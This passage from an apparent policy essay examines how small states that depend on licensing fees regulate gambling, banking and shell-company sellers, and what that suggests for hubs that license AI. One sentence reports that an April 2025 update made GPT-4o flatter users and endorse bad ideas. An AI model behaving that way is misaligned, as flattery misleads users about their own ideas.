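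The argument has a gap when it moves from companies to gamblers. Delaware needs a good reputation with the people who choose where to incorporate, who are mainly managers, but a bad law would mainly hurt shareholders. Shareholders have some protection because they can pay less for shares in a badly governed company, and managers notice. Barzuza (2008) thought this was not enough and proposed tying Delaware's tax to companies' performance, so that the state would gain when shareholders did.

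Her proposal would backfire in a gambling hub. A company's good performance benefits its shareholders, but an online casino's revenue is the money its players lose. Malta's compliance contribution already rises with a licensee's revenue, so the state collects a little more when players lose more.

In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla. Tesla reincorporated in Texas that summer, and other companies considered leaving Delaware. In March 2025 Delaware's legislature made it harder for shareholders to sue controlling owners. *Should Corporate Law Go Private* (2025) finds that interest-group politics shaped the amendments in ways that seem inconsistent with the state's stated aim of defending its incorporation business, so a wish to protect state income may not fully explain them.

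Delaware's amendments are a problem for the reputation argument. In remarks published by the Cato Institute, one speaker put the money at stake at about a third of the state's revenue and described the old assumption that Delaware would never endanger it. If the amendments were a mistake, then local lawyers and large customers can talk even a state with that much to lose into making one. If they were a shrewd way to protect the state's incorporation business, Delaware kept its customers by giving shareholders less. In either case, the example offers little reassurance to someone relying on a gambling hub to protect players.

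### American banks under two supervisors

The best statistical evidence comes from American banks, because a federal law created something close to an experiment. Under a policy introduced in 1994, federal and state examiners take turns inspecting most state-chartered banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. Because the examiner changes on a fixed schedule, researchers can compare how federal and state examiners treat the same bank under the same rules. Comparing different banks under strict and lenient supervisors would normally prove little, since a weak bank may seek out the lenient one.

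*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2014) used every such examination from 1996 to 2010. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. For downgrades to 3 or worse, the federal share was 69%. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the management rating, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

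The true difference may be larger, because banks knew roughly when federal examiners were due and some began tidying their books two quarters ahead.

The later record suggests that the federal examiners were not simply too harsh. Bank failures were more common in states where the gap was wide. A bank with a history of wide gaps was also more likely to end up in severe distress, by about 40% for each standard deviation increase in the gap. These are correlations, and Agarwal and colleagues say that treating them as causal would require further assumptions.

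They then looked at what widened the gap. The figures below show how much more lenient state examiners became, relative to federal ones, for a one-standard-deviation change in each factor.

| Factor | Widening of the gap | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | about 50% | Protecting local jobs and lending |
| A larger bank | about 30% | Fees, jobs, complexity or the bank's ability to leave |
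| Examiners whom financial firms seldom hire later | about 25% | Weaker staff |
| Slower growth in local house prices | about 20% | Protecting the local economy |
| Less spending on training | about 10% | Weaker staff |

The state supervisors were most lenient with banks when the local economy was weakest, which is also when a bank is most likely to need a strict examiner. This leniency was not explained by measures of corruption or by the "revolving door", in which examiners go easy on banks in the hope of jobs there. The lenient states were the ones whose examiners seldom moved to the industry. This is what the finance curse would predict, since it attributes leniency to ordinary concern for the local economy and does not require corruption.

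State supervisors disputed the findings. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (2012), their professional association, sent the researchers comments on an early version. In American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax*, one critic alleged bias because two of the four authors worked for the Federal Reserve, which employs some of the federal examiners. The article reported that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the other federal examiner, accounted for 65% of downgrades among the banks it shared with states, a figure that fell to 60% in the study's 2013 version. The revision was modest, and the alleged bias doesn't explain why the gap varied with local unemployment.

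In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) used the same rotation to measure the effects of strict supervision during the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that happened to get a federal examiner early in the crisis faced stricter supervision throughout it. Their chance of failing rose by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.4%, and they closed about a year sooner. When they failed, the deposit insurer's losses relative to assets were around 9% lower. But these banks also lent less, employed fewer people and had fewer branches.

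So leniency supported some local jobs and credit, while a national insurance fund covered the losses. A gambling hub faces a similar choice, except that the losses fall on players abroad. The comparison is imperfect because a state bank supervisor faces two restraints that a hub's regulator does not: the supervisor also answers to local depositors, and a federal supervisor will check the same bank the next year.

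There is much stronger evidence that regulators are lenient out of concern for the local economy than that they are lenient to protect their own budgets. States fund their bank supervision by charging the banks, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for examinations. Agarwal and colleagues had no data on what each bank paid, so they used its size as a proxy, but size could matter for any of the reasons in the table. In the euro area too, local supervisors gave larger banks preferential treatment, according to *Supranational supervision*. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) studied the funding question directly, but it remains a working paper, and Manela's *Working papers* page now lists it under "Not so working papers".

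### Anonymous companies by email

If dependence always led to leniency, tax havens would be the easiest places to buy an anonymous shell company. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this by trying to buy such companies. A shell company has no real business, and criminals use it to hold money without showing their names. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires that someone be able to trace each company to its beneficial owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firm selling the company asks the buyer for identification.

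The researchers invented 21 consultants from different countries and emailed firms that sell companies. In 2010 and 2011 they made 7,146 approaches to 3,773 firms, of which 1,785 were in the United States, 444 in other rich OECD countries, 505 in offshore centres and 1,039 in developing countries. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the seller needed. Some of the consultants' profiles suggested corruption or terrorist financing, and the researchers assigned the profiles at random.

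*Global Shell Games* (Sharman, 2014) reports that about half of the replies from sellers of shell companies did not ask for certified photo identification, and a quarter asked for no photo identification at all. The sellers mostly treated risky and harmless customers alike. Firms in tax havens applied the rules much more rigorously than firms in OECD countries. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues), a related study of 1,639 firms in 176 countries, found the same ranking. It also found that firms in tax havens reacted when an email mentioned international law.

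The researchers measured whether sellers asked for proper identification. Refusals were a separate outcome, although the finding is sometimes misreported as tax havens refusing more requests. They also tested private firms, so the result is only indirect evidence about regulators. A haven's firms might be careful because the regulator inspects them, or because they have more experience with foreign customers. In many countries nobody regulates the sellers at all.

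Still, the history suggests that the cause was outside pressure. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour*, compare the experiment with a record of financial secrecy and money-laundering laws in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. In 2000 most offshore centres had weaker laws than the big economies. Large countries and international bodies then pressed them in particular, and by 2015 (and largely by 2010) the offshore centres had stricter laws on paper than most of the countries pressing them. The first round of emails went out after much of that change.

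The big economies put less pressure on themselves than on the havens, and their own firms did worse than the havens' firms. Dependence on finance can't explain that difference, since the havens depend on it more. Their dependence may even have made the pressure work, because a small centre cut off from the world's banks would lose its main industry.

The pressure had limited effect on how firms behaved. Sharman found almost no relation between a country's FATF score and its firms' behavior. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with 5,400 comparable approaches from a pool of over 6,000 firms, they saw no improvement worldwide and possibly a decline, despite a decade of new rules. A threatened state can pass a law quickly and satisfy an assessor with its text. Making firms obey the law takes longer, and fewer outsiders check whether they do.

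### Gambling regulators under threat

Nevada legalised casinos in 1931 and for twenty years did little to keep gangsters out of them. In November 1950 a US Senate committee under Estes Kefauver held hearings in Las Vegas. It learned that a member of the state's casino licensing commission was a casino executive, and that the lieutenant governor owned shares in casinos. Senators then proposed a federal tax on gambling receipts that might have closed the industry.

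The state's reforms followed slowly. Nevada created a Gaming Control Board in 1955, a year after a Las Vegas newspaper used an undercover man to expose gangsters' hidden ownership of a casino. The state added a separate commission in 1959, and in 1960 it published a "black book" of men whom casinos had to keep out. In 1961 Robert Kennedy, the new U.S. attorney general, planned to raid the casinos with federal agents, and Governor Grant Sawyer flew to Washington to talk him out of it. Sawyer's best argument was that Nevada was now policing the casinos itself.

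Nevada is the strongest case for the reputation argument, although the state became strict only after the threat. Even then, it was better at excluding well-known criminals than at finding those who kept their involvement hidden. In the late 1970s, the evidence that organised crime was still taking cash out of Las Vegas casinos before it was counted came largely from an FBI investigation.

Alderney's regulator faced a test on 15 April 2011, when American prosecutors charged the founders of three online poker companies. One of the companies, Full Tilt Poker, held Alderney licences. The prosecutors later alleged that at the end of March Full Tilt owed players about $390 million but had about $60 million in the bank. The regulator suspended the licences on 29 June, about eleven weeks after the charges, and revoked them in September. It found that Full Tilt had been reporting money as available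 when the American authorities had already seized it.

The regulator commissioned an independent report from Peter Dean, a former chairman of Britain's Gambling Commission, who concluded in 2012 that it had met its legal obligations and was right to suspend the company's licence. His findings clear the regulator of protecting a large licensee once it knew the facts, but they don't show that the regulator, which had been relying on the company's own figures, would have found the shortfall on its own. The American case mattered at least as much for the information it revealed as for any threat it posed to the island.

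The largest of the three, PokerStars, held an Isle of Man licence and began repaying its American players within weeks. The Isle of Man required licensees to protect players' money, and no foreign ultimatum seems to have prompted that rule. The rule is rare evidence for the reputation argument because it was in place before the trouble started. PokerStars later took over Full Tilt in a settlement with the American government, through which Full Tilt's players got their money back.

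Kahnawake's regulator dealt with a different kind of fraud, in which insiders at the poker site UltimateBet used hidden software to see other players' cards for several years up to early 2008. Players uncovered the cheating themselves, partly by showing that certain accounts won far more than skill or luck could explain. The Kahnawake Gaming Commission hired a former head of New Jersey's gambling enforcement to investigate. The commission named Russell Hamilton, a former poker world champion, as the main culprit, fined the site $1.5 million and had it refund about $22 million.

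But UltimateBet kept its licence. Its parent company belonged to Joseph Norton, who had been grand chief of Kahnawake when the council founded the commission. The decision doesn't prove favouritism, since any regulator might hesitate to close a business that is repaying its victims. It still left customers exposed. When American prosecutors acted against UltimateBet's sister site in 2011, players on both sites lost access to their money, and Americans waited until 2017 to be repaid through their own government.

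Kahnawake also had less to lose than Alderney. From 2007 Britain let gambling companies from outside Europe advertise there only if their home jurisdiction was on an approved list, which included Alderney and the Isle of Man but not Kahnawake. Alderney, which had market access to protect, imposed the harsher penalty, as the decision rule would predict, but two cases are too few to show that the list caused the difference.

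The Isle of Man has taken much more enforcement action lately. In April 2024 its police raided King Gaming, an online gambling company, as part of a fraud and money-laundering investigation, and the Gambling Supervision Commission suspended the company's licence. In August 2024 the BBC reported that a Chinese court had heard how staff of a connected business defrauded people in China from a hotel in Douglas, the island's capital. In August 2025 the commission fined Celton Manx, the company behind the Asian betting brand SBOBET, about £3.9 million for weak controls against money laundering.

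These actions had an economic cost for the island, since online gambling is still about a seventh of its GDP. They came as the island prepared for an inspection due in 2026 by Moneyval, the Council of Europe body that checks countries against the FATF's standards. A bad result could put the island on the FATF's grey list of countries under increased monitoring, which would make banks more suspicious of its companies. Nobody outside the commission can say how much the commission would have done without the inspection, and some of the cases must have begun well before it. Its record after the inspection will be better evidence of whether dependence makes it lenient.

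In Nevada and Alderney, a more powerful government acted before the regulator did, and on the Isle of Man an inspection was approaching. Kahnawake acted after its players had published the evidence, and was the most lenient of the four. This order of events can't prove that the threats caused the strictness, but it makes it hard to argue that concern for reputation is enough to make a regulator strict without someone outside the state who can both discover a failure and penalize the state for it.

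### What is different about AI

We can still only infer how a state that lived off AI licences would behave. Research on capture in AI has mostly concerned lobbying over whether to have rules at all. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), when there were hardly any AI regulators to capture. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, in which companies affect which problems officials work on (15 interviews), followed by advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9). They mainly feared weak regulation or none.

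The AI industry has since become more open about its spending. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a political campaign group that started with more than $100 million. That is more than Malta's gambling regulator collects in a year. A small state selling AI licences would be dealing with companies that can afford to lobby much larger governments.

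Under the decision rule, a hub that licensed only the most capable models would have so few licensees that it could hardly refuse any of them. The bank study also suggests this, since it found more leniency towards large banks, even though no bank could have mattered as much to an American state as a leading AI developer could to an island. Romano's case for optimism is weaker here too, because a hub with three or four licensees has few others that a scandal could drive away.

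State bank examiners were most lenient when assessing the quality of management, where they had the most discretion. Anyone can email a seller of shell companies to check whether it asks for a passport, but deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to deploy takes much more judgement, particularly while technical standards are missing. A lenient authority could therefore approve almost anything and give reasons that sound respectable.

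Harm from AI software may also be harder to notice than cheating at online poker. UltimateBet's players could compare records of their own games, but someone turned down for a job by a screening system sees one rejection and usually no reason. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through its system and got none. In May 2025 a federal court in California let his claim of age discrimination go forward on behalf of other applicants. Workday denies that its software discriminates. Few people will have a hundred rejections from one supplier to use as evidence, and it would be even harder to trace the harm to a foreign state that had licensed the software.

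Many of the people harmed by an AI system would never have been the licensee's customers. A cheated poker player can warn others and move to another site, which hurts the operator. Job applicants have no say in which hiring software an employer uses. A hub could therefore keep an excellent reputation among the companies that buy AI systems while those systems harmed people who had never heard of the hub.

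The possible harm from AI is also larger. Full Tilt could lose only its players' deposits, and PokerStars was rich enough to repay them. Gambling addiction does damage well beyond deposits, but hubs have seldom had to pay for it. A serious AI failure could cost more than a small state produces in a year, and there may be no company to cover the loss.

Approval also goes out of date faster for an AI system than for a gambling game. A gambling laboratory can test a game and record a digital fingerprint of its software, and the regulator can later check that the live version still matches. AI companies change their systems often. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update within days. A system can also behave differently without an update, when a customer gives it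 new instructions or connects it to new tools.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count. Somebody has to decide which changes are substantial, perhaps many times a year and mostly out of public view. An authority afraid of losing a licensee would find it easier to call a change minor than to refuse a licence.

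The outside threat might also be weaker for an AI hub. The US federal government had no stake in Nevada's casinos, and Britain could drop Alderney from its list with little harm to itself. But the governments most able to threaten an AI hub may be those whose own companies hold its licences, and they would have reason to want those companies treated leniently. Countries that mostly buy AI from abroad would have better reasons to object, but some would be nearly as dependent on the licensees as the hub is.

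## Making the regulator independent of money and ministers

A government that depends partly on its licensees for income can still make the regulator somewhat more independent of them by deciding who pays the regulator, who appoints its heads, and what jobs they may take afterwards. But the state remains as dependent as before, so the ministers who set up these protections may later have reasons to bypass them.

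The OECD published the best-known guidance on regulators' independence in *The Governance of Regulators* (2014) and *Creating a Culture of Independence* (2017). It advises governments to watch the moments when a regulator is easiest to influence, such as when ministers set its budget or fill a vacancy. The OECD mainly had in mind regulators of energy, telecoms and transport. Customers of those industries mostly live in the same country as the regulator and can complain to its politicians, which a hub's foreign gamblers can't do.

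### Who pays the regulator

A regulator can be funded by taxes or by fees from its licensees. With tax funding, companies have no direct control over the regulator's budget, but a finance minister can withhold money from a regulator that upsets an important company. The OECD therefore favours budgets that run for several years. Fees free the regulator from yearly bargaining with ministers and spare taxpayers the cost of policing a profitable industry, but they also make its income depend on companies it may have to close.

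The clearest example of fee funding going wrong is the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks. Fees from those banks funded the office, and a bank could switch to a charter under another regulator. A Senate inquiry found in 2011 that the largest bank, Washington Mutual, had paid 12% to 15% of the office's budget. Examiners reported serious problems with the bank's lending year after year, but their superiors did little before it collapsed in 2008. The office's director had called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". Congress abolished the office but kept the regulator of national banks, which was also funded by fees, so fees alone were probably not the problem. They were more dangerous when one bank paid a large share of them and could leave.

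The way a regulator calculates its fees can weaken its financial dependence on individual licensees. Suppose it costs €14 million a year to run and 300 licensees share the bill equally, at about €46,700 each. If it revokes one licence, the other 299 each pay about €156 more, and the regulator loses no income. New York's Department of Financial Services charges banks and insurers for its costs in roughly this way. With a flat fee per licence, as in Curaçao, the regulator loses the revoked company's fee. But a regulator that can pass on any bill has little reason to economise. The OECD says that regulators should not set their own fees without an outside check.

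Fees can also bring in plenty of money without producing much supervision. Curaçao's supervisory fee of €22,960 would raise about €14.2 million a year if all 617 licensees paid in full, almost exactly what the Malta Gaming Authority (MGA) spends. But the island's regulator has about 40 employees, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *CGA Explains Leadership Structure as Two Directors Oversee Curaçao's Gambling Regulator*, while the MGA had 183 at the end of 2025. Menary and Kunti collected lower staff estimates for both regulators. Lack of money doesn't seem to explain Curaçao's small staff, unless many licensees don't pay or much of the money goes to contractors.

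### Where the surplus and the fines go

The Malta Gaming Authority's accounts for 2025 show how much of a regulator's income can pass straight through it.

| Item | € million |
|---|---|
| Compliance contributions and levies | 74.5 |
| Licence and application fees | 8.1 |
| Other revenue | 1.7 |
| Unclaimed player funds and net interest | 0.8 |
| Running costs | −14.3 |
| Paid to the government | −69.2 |
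| Added to the authority's reserve | 1.6 |

Malta's *Gaming Act* (2018) requires the authority to pay the government whatever remains after it covers its costs, provides for contingencies and builds up a reserve. Spending less on inspectors therefore leaves more for the government, whose minister responsible for gambling approves the authority's budget and may amend it.

At the authority's average staff cost of about €47,600, twenty more inspectors would cost about €950,000 a year and reduce the payment to the treasury by 1.4%. Ministers who refused such a request would find it hard to blame a shortage of money. The authority's reserve of €4.4 million would cover less than four months of its costs. A larger reserve would let it keep working if licensees left suddenly or a minister delayed its budget.

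The Malta Financial Services Authority, by contrast, had no surplus to pay the government in 2024 or 2025. Ministers have less reason to treat a regulator as a source of revenue if it only covers its costs. The state can tax the industry through its tax office instead. This wouldn't reduce its income from licensees, but the people deciding on a licence would no longer collect most of the money that depends on it.

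A regulator that keeps the fines it imposes may punish companies to balance its budget, and may prefer breaches that are easy to prove over ones that do the most harm. In Britain, gambling fines go to the government's general fund, while companies that settle a case instead often pay money towards reducing gambling harm. In Malta, penalties count as the regulator's revenue, but the MGA issued only €203,270 of them in 2025. That was about 0.2% of its revenue and less than half the €500,000 maximum that the law sets for a single serious breach. With penalties this small, nobody at the authority has a financial motive to punish, but the total doesn't show whether licensees behaved well or the authority was lenient. It also excludes fines for failures to prevent money laundering, which a separate Maltese agency imposes.

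### Who appoints and dismisses its heads

Ministers can appoint a regulator's heads alone or share the decision with a parliament, an independent panel or both. Ministers are accountable to voters for their choices. Sharing the decision makes it harder to install a friend of the industry, but it takes longer, and the parties may divide the posts among themselves. The OECD recommends published criteria and an open selection process. It also advises governments to set terms that don't end with an election, so that a new government can't replace everyone at once.

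Under Malta's Gaming Act, the minister responsible for gaming appoints the regulator's chair and four to six other governors for at most three years, and may reappoint them. The minister can also remove a governor who is unfit for office "in the opinion of the Minister". In recent years that minister has also been the economy minister, so a governor who wants to be reappointed has to stay on good terms with someone whose job is to attract business.

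The Act bars licensees' employees, members of parliament and anyone with a financial interest in gambling from being governors. But it also calls for the minister to choose people able to represent the views of "the industry and players". Ministers in the foreign players' home countries have no say in the appointments.

The chair and board received €77,500 between them in 2025, which suggests that the posts are part-time and their holders earn most of their income elsewhere. In a country of Malta's size, a lawyer or accountant may struggle to find clients with no connection to gambling. Better-paid board members with fewer outside interests would be more independent, and tripling the board's pay would add only about 1% to the authority's costs.

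A long term is useful only if the government can't cut it short. Hungary's data protection commissioner began a six-year term in 2008, but the government replaced his office with a new authority and ended his term in January 2012. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014, more than two years after he lost his post, that this had violated the independence EU law guaranteed him. In Britain, ministers pushed out the chair of the competition regulator in January 2025 because they wanted more emphasis on economic growth. They appointed Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, as interim chair. Both cases come from outside gambling, but they show what to look for: early departures, posts left empty and reorganisations that remove a particular official.

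### Whether it also promotes the industry

The MGA's chair has described the authority's dual role as regulator and adviser to the government. The law goes further and lists "economic growth" and Malta's development as a centre of gambling expertise among the aims of regulation. It also requires the public interest to prevail where it conflicts with economic considerations, which is sensible but works only if someone acknowledges the conflict.

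In 2025 the Malta Gaming Authority spent €501,819 on promotion, about two and a half times what it imposed in penalties. The accounts don't show how much of this went on attracting business, and some of it may have paid for information that players need. But the authority also had a stand at SiGMA, a gambling trade fair, in September 2025, and its website describes how Malta presented "its gaming jurisdiction" at another in Barcelona in January 2026. Regulators have good reasons to attend trade fairs, since they can explain new rules and hear about new products, but they don't need to promote the jurisdiction there. Malta already has a separate foundation, GamingMalta, for that.

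The United States' Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict of duties. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and regulated the safety of their rigs. In 2008 government investigators found that some of its staff had accepted gifts from the companies. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers, a presidential commission concluded that the pursuit of revenue had long taken priority over safety. The government then split leasing, revenue collection and safety inspections among three bodies.

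Promotion can also come from advisers. In 2024, Swedish public radio secretly recorded Aideen Shortt, a public relations adviser on the team that designed Curaçao's new licensing system, talking to a reporter posing as a casino founder. Menary and Kunti report that Shortt agreed the island made "lower demands" than Sweden on responsible gambling and money laundering. The old licensing system was still in force then. Shortt says the broadcaster gave her no chance to reply, which its producer disputes. If the recording is representative, a reform meant to make Curaçao stricter was promoted partly by suggesting that the island would still be laxer than other places.

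### Who may instruct it

Elected governments have a legitimate claim to set gambling policy. They might, for example, ban licensees from offering credit to players and expect the regulator to enforce the ban. The danger comes when a minister intervenes in one company's case. A common compromise lets ministers give the regulator general instructions but not decide individual cases. The OECD adds that the law should define the power to give instructions and that outsiders should be able to see when ministers use it.

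Malta follows the compromise in part. The minister may give the authority written directions "of a general character" on matters affecting the public interest, and the same article requires the authority to act independently and take no instructions from any other body on the general regulation of the industry. The article doesn't require the minister to publish the directions. The board must also follow the minister's policy guidelines, and the authority must consult the minister before it issues binding rules for a whole category of companies. If the authority changed a policy, an outsider couldn't easily tell whether the change was its own decision.

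Gibraltar's regulator is less separate from ministers than Malta's, because the government itself grants the licences, but this at least makes it clear who is to blame for a bad decision. In Malta, a minister who has spent years choosing the regulator's governors and approving its budget can still point to its independence when a decision turns out badly.

Separating investigators from decision-makers within the regulator makes it harder to rig a case through one friendly official. Since 2019 the Malta Gaming Authority has had a committee that evaluates breaches and considers what action to take. The authority's *Our Structure* describes six members drawn from different directorates. The committee offers some protection against one corrupt colleague, but less against pressure on the whole authority, because all six members work for it.

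### Where its people come from and go

A regulator that refused to hire people from the industry would be easier to fool, because they know where companies hide things. Gibraltar made Andrew Lyman its Gambling Commissioner after he had run regulatory affairs at William Hill, a bookmaker that held a licence there. Someone with that background understands a licensee's systems better than most civil servants, but may also share the company's view of which rules matter.

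Some officials move in the other direction. Mario Galea resigned from senior posts at the Lotteries and Gaming Authority, the MGA's predecessor, in 2008 and 2013, and then became a consultant. Reuben Portanier, who also ran that authority, went on to a gambling consultancy. Others stay in public service, such as Carl Brincat, the MGA's chief executive until 2024, who now sits on the board of Malta's financial regulator. These examples don't show how many staff leave for licensees, and the MGA's accounts give no figures.

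Two former senior MGA officials have faced criminal charges. Prosecutors charged the chief executive from 2018 to 2020 with trading in influence, over his dealings with a casino owner. In a separate case, they charged a former chief technology officer with offences including money laundering. Both pleaded not guilty. The charges don't establish that any licensee received a favour.

Research on the revolving door is mixed. The study of American bank examiners found more leniency in states whose examiners seldom moved to the industry. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi 2014) found that more examiners left for banks when enforcement was intense, which suggests that banks were paying for their knowledge of the rules. Strictness would then make an examiner more employable. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann 2018)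 found the opposite among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Patent examiners are probably the closer comparison for licensing, because one person largely decides whether an applicant gets something valuable.

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which a former official may not work for companies the regulator oversees. On a small island this could mean a year without suitable work, so good candidates may not apply unless someone pays them for that year. At the MGA's average staff cost, a year's paid leave for ten departing specialists would cost about €476,000, slightly less than the authority spends on promotion. Senior staff would cost more, but an authority that hands over €69 million a year could afford it.

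### Curaçao's new regulator loses its board

The law that created the Curaçao Gaming Authority in December 2024 appeared to protect the regulator's independence. A supervisory board of three to five people oversees the regulator's directors and approves their budget and annual report, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Justice Minister Holds Political Responsibility for Independent Curaçao Gaming Authority*. Ministers propose the board's members, but must follow an approved profile and take advice from a foundation that monitors public bodies. One minister is politically responsible for the regulator and meets its directors at least twice a year.

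All three members of the first board resigned in September 2025, after about nine months, for reasons that remain unclear. Local media linked the resignations to a dispute between Javier Silvania, the finance minister behind the new law, and the head of the tax office. Silvania resigned in October after someone leaked a recording of an argument between the two men.

Accounts differ on who then took charge. The gambling site Gaming.net reported in *Curaçao Gambling Authority Taken Over by PM Amid Board Resignations* that Prime Minister Gilmar Pisas assumed control on 13 October and met the regulator's management. The regulator says political responsibility passed from the finance minister to the justice minister in September, and doesn't mention a takeover. Perhaps the prime minister stepped in only briefly. Either way, the new board didn't start work until March 2026, so the directors had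 no board to supervise them for about six months.

In January 2026 it was unclear whether prosecutors were investigating Curaçao's gambling regulator. Correspondence suggested that they might be, but the regulator said it knew of no investigation, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Debate Intensifies Over Gaming Authority and Regulatory Reform in Curaçao* (2026). The body that monitors the island's public finances mentioned "signals" about integrity but gave no details.

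The next dispute was about Galea's company, Random Consulting, which had advised the government since 2022 and ran the online portal through which gambling companies applied for licences. In July 2026 the new finance minister, Charles Cooper, alleged that it was receiving 8.3 million guilders (roughly €4 million) a year without a public tender. The company denied this. Curaçao Chronicle's *Random Consulting Denies ANG 8.3 Million Annual Payment Claim* gives the company's figures: €15,406 in 2022, nothing in 2023, €884,250 in 2024 and €2,526,750 in 2025. The company said it had postponed some payments at the government's request and that Cooper himself had attended a meeting about this.

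In August, Cooper put the payments for 2025 at 11.5 million guilders, more than twice the company's figure, and claimed that the company managed 200 to 300 million guilders a year, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Cooper Questions Millions in Gaming Payments, Raises Concerns Over Random Consulting Contract*. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the industry's fees. Random Consulting puts all of Curaçao's licensing revenue at about $37.5 million a year, and 200 million guilders is about three times that. Either the minister's figure or the company's may be wrong.

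Later reporting undermined the original allegation. Curaçao Chronicle's *Parliament Demands Full Disclosure* reports that the 8.3 million guilders seem to have been a wider budget item for implementing the new law, and that nobody has established that the company received that amount each year. The prime minister said the regulator's board could choose one of ten international firms to investigate the contract. A member of parliament from the governing party asked for the invoices and for a promise that parliament would see the whole report.

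Random Consulting, a contractor, says it helped process applications, managed the licensing system and assisted applicants. A criminal complaint by Luigi Faneyte, a forensic investigator, alleged that the company was in effect deciding who got a licence. Random Consulting denies this, and prosecutors have brought no charges. But a company that helps applicants through a process it also administers has a conflict of interest, even if it never makes the final decision.

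A security failure ended the contract before anyone had settled the argument about money. A German investigative journalist had got into the portal. According to a politician's statement in Curaçao Chronicle's *MAN Leader Demands Resignation of Curaçao Gaming Authority Director*, the regulator confirmed that someone using a false identity had access from December 2025 to September 2026. Reporters obtained thousands of confidential documents, including passport copies and internal assessments of applicants. In October the regulator permanently closed the portal and ended its agreements with the company. Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao Gaming Authority Shuts Down Online Gambling Portal* reports that existing licences remained valid, but the regulator had to handle licensing through temporary arrangements.

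The investigation was still unfinished in mid-October. Cooper had said in July that he would file a criminal complaint against the regulator, but on his lawyers' advice he was waiting for the findings, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Finance Minister Cooper Has Yet to File Criminal Complaint*.

Curaçao's law divided power between directors, a board and a minister, but it didn't ensure that the board had members. Staggered terms would have made it less likely that all the seats fell empty together, though members could still have resigned at once. The law could also have let an outside body, such as the island's court of auditors, appoint temporary members once seats had been empty for, say, 60 days. A board might not have caught the intruder, who still had access six months after the new board arrived, but it could have asked why so much of the licensing process depended on one company.

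The minister's intervention complicates the case for keeping politicians away from regulators. His figures may have been badly wrong, and his predecessor was a rival in his own party, but the contract might never have been investigated without him. Independence from ministers can also protect a regulator from scrutiny of its mistakes, so someone else must be able to demand its invoices. A public audit office that reports to parliament could do this without giving ministers influence over licensing decisions.

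### Independence in AI laws

The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". They must have enough money and expert staff, and governments must report on this to the European Commission every two years. The Act doesn't say who should appoint an authority's heads, how long they should serve or when a government may dismiss them. A ministry department could therefore qualify as long as it behaved impartially, which outsiders would find hard to check.

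EU data protection law is much stricter. Its authorities may not take instructions from anyone and must have their own staff and a separate public budget. Their heads serve for at least four years, and a government can dismiss them early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. Some AI supervisors will have this protection because the AI Act assigns supervision of most high-risk uses in policing, border control and the courts to data protection authorities or to bodies with equivalent safeguards. Supervisors of hiring and education software might not have it, although companies sell those products across the Union and a state that depends on those companies would gain more from treating them leniently.

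The Act does deal with one conflict that Curaçao's contract illustrates. The authorities that approve outside assessors may not sell consultancy services, and the officials who decide on an assessor can't be the ones who evaluated it. But the Act has no general ban on regulators promoting the industry. Malta has given part of its AI supervision to the Digital Innovation Authority, which, like the gambling authority, is both regulator and promoter. It has a legal duty to promote the country as a place for new technology.

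New York's RAISE Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services and makes the AI developers it covers share the office's costs. The governor appoints the department's head with the state senate's consent, while the separately elected attorney general brings cases for penalties. Since the office recovers its total costs, it wouldn't lose money if a developer left, but the remaining developers would pay more. If four companies split $14 million equally and one left, each of the others would pay about $4.7 million instead of $3.5 million. That could lead them to lobby for a smaller office, or for keeping a reckless competitor on the list of developers that share the costs.

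The sums are trivial for companies of this size. The New York law applies to developers that do business in the state, so a company can't escape the office just by moving its headquarters. Washington Mutual, by contrast, could have changed its regulator. A small state that licensed AI for use elsewhere would lack New York's advantage. It could still copy the cost-sharing rule, but would need to guarantee the regulator's budget from taxes in case its few licensees all left at once.

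The authority might find it harder to hire staff than to raise money. A leading AI company may pay a researcher ten times the MGA's average staff cost, and an authority on a small island would probably have to buy its technical testing from outside. Many of the people able to test the most capable models have worked, or hope to work, for the companies that build them. Curaçao's experience suggests that the authority should at least own its licensing system and the test results, publish its contracts and be able to replace a supplier without stopping work. This is an inference from a gambling regulator, but an AI authority would probably depend more on its suppliers, because testing a frontier model takes far more specialised knowledge than running a licensing website.

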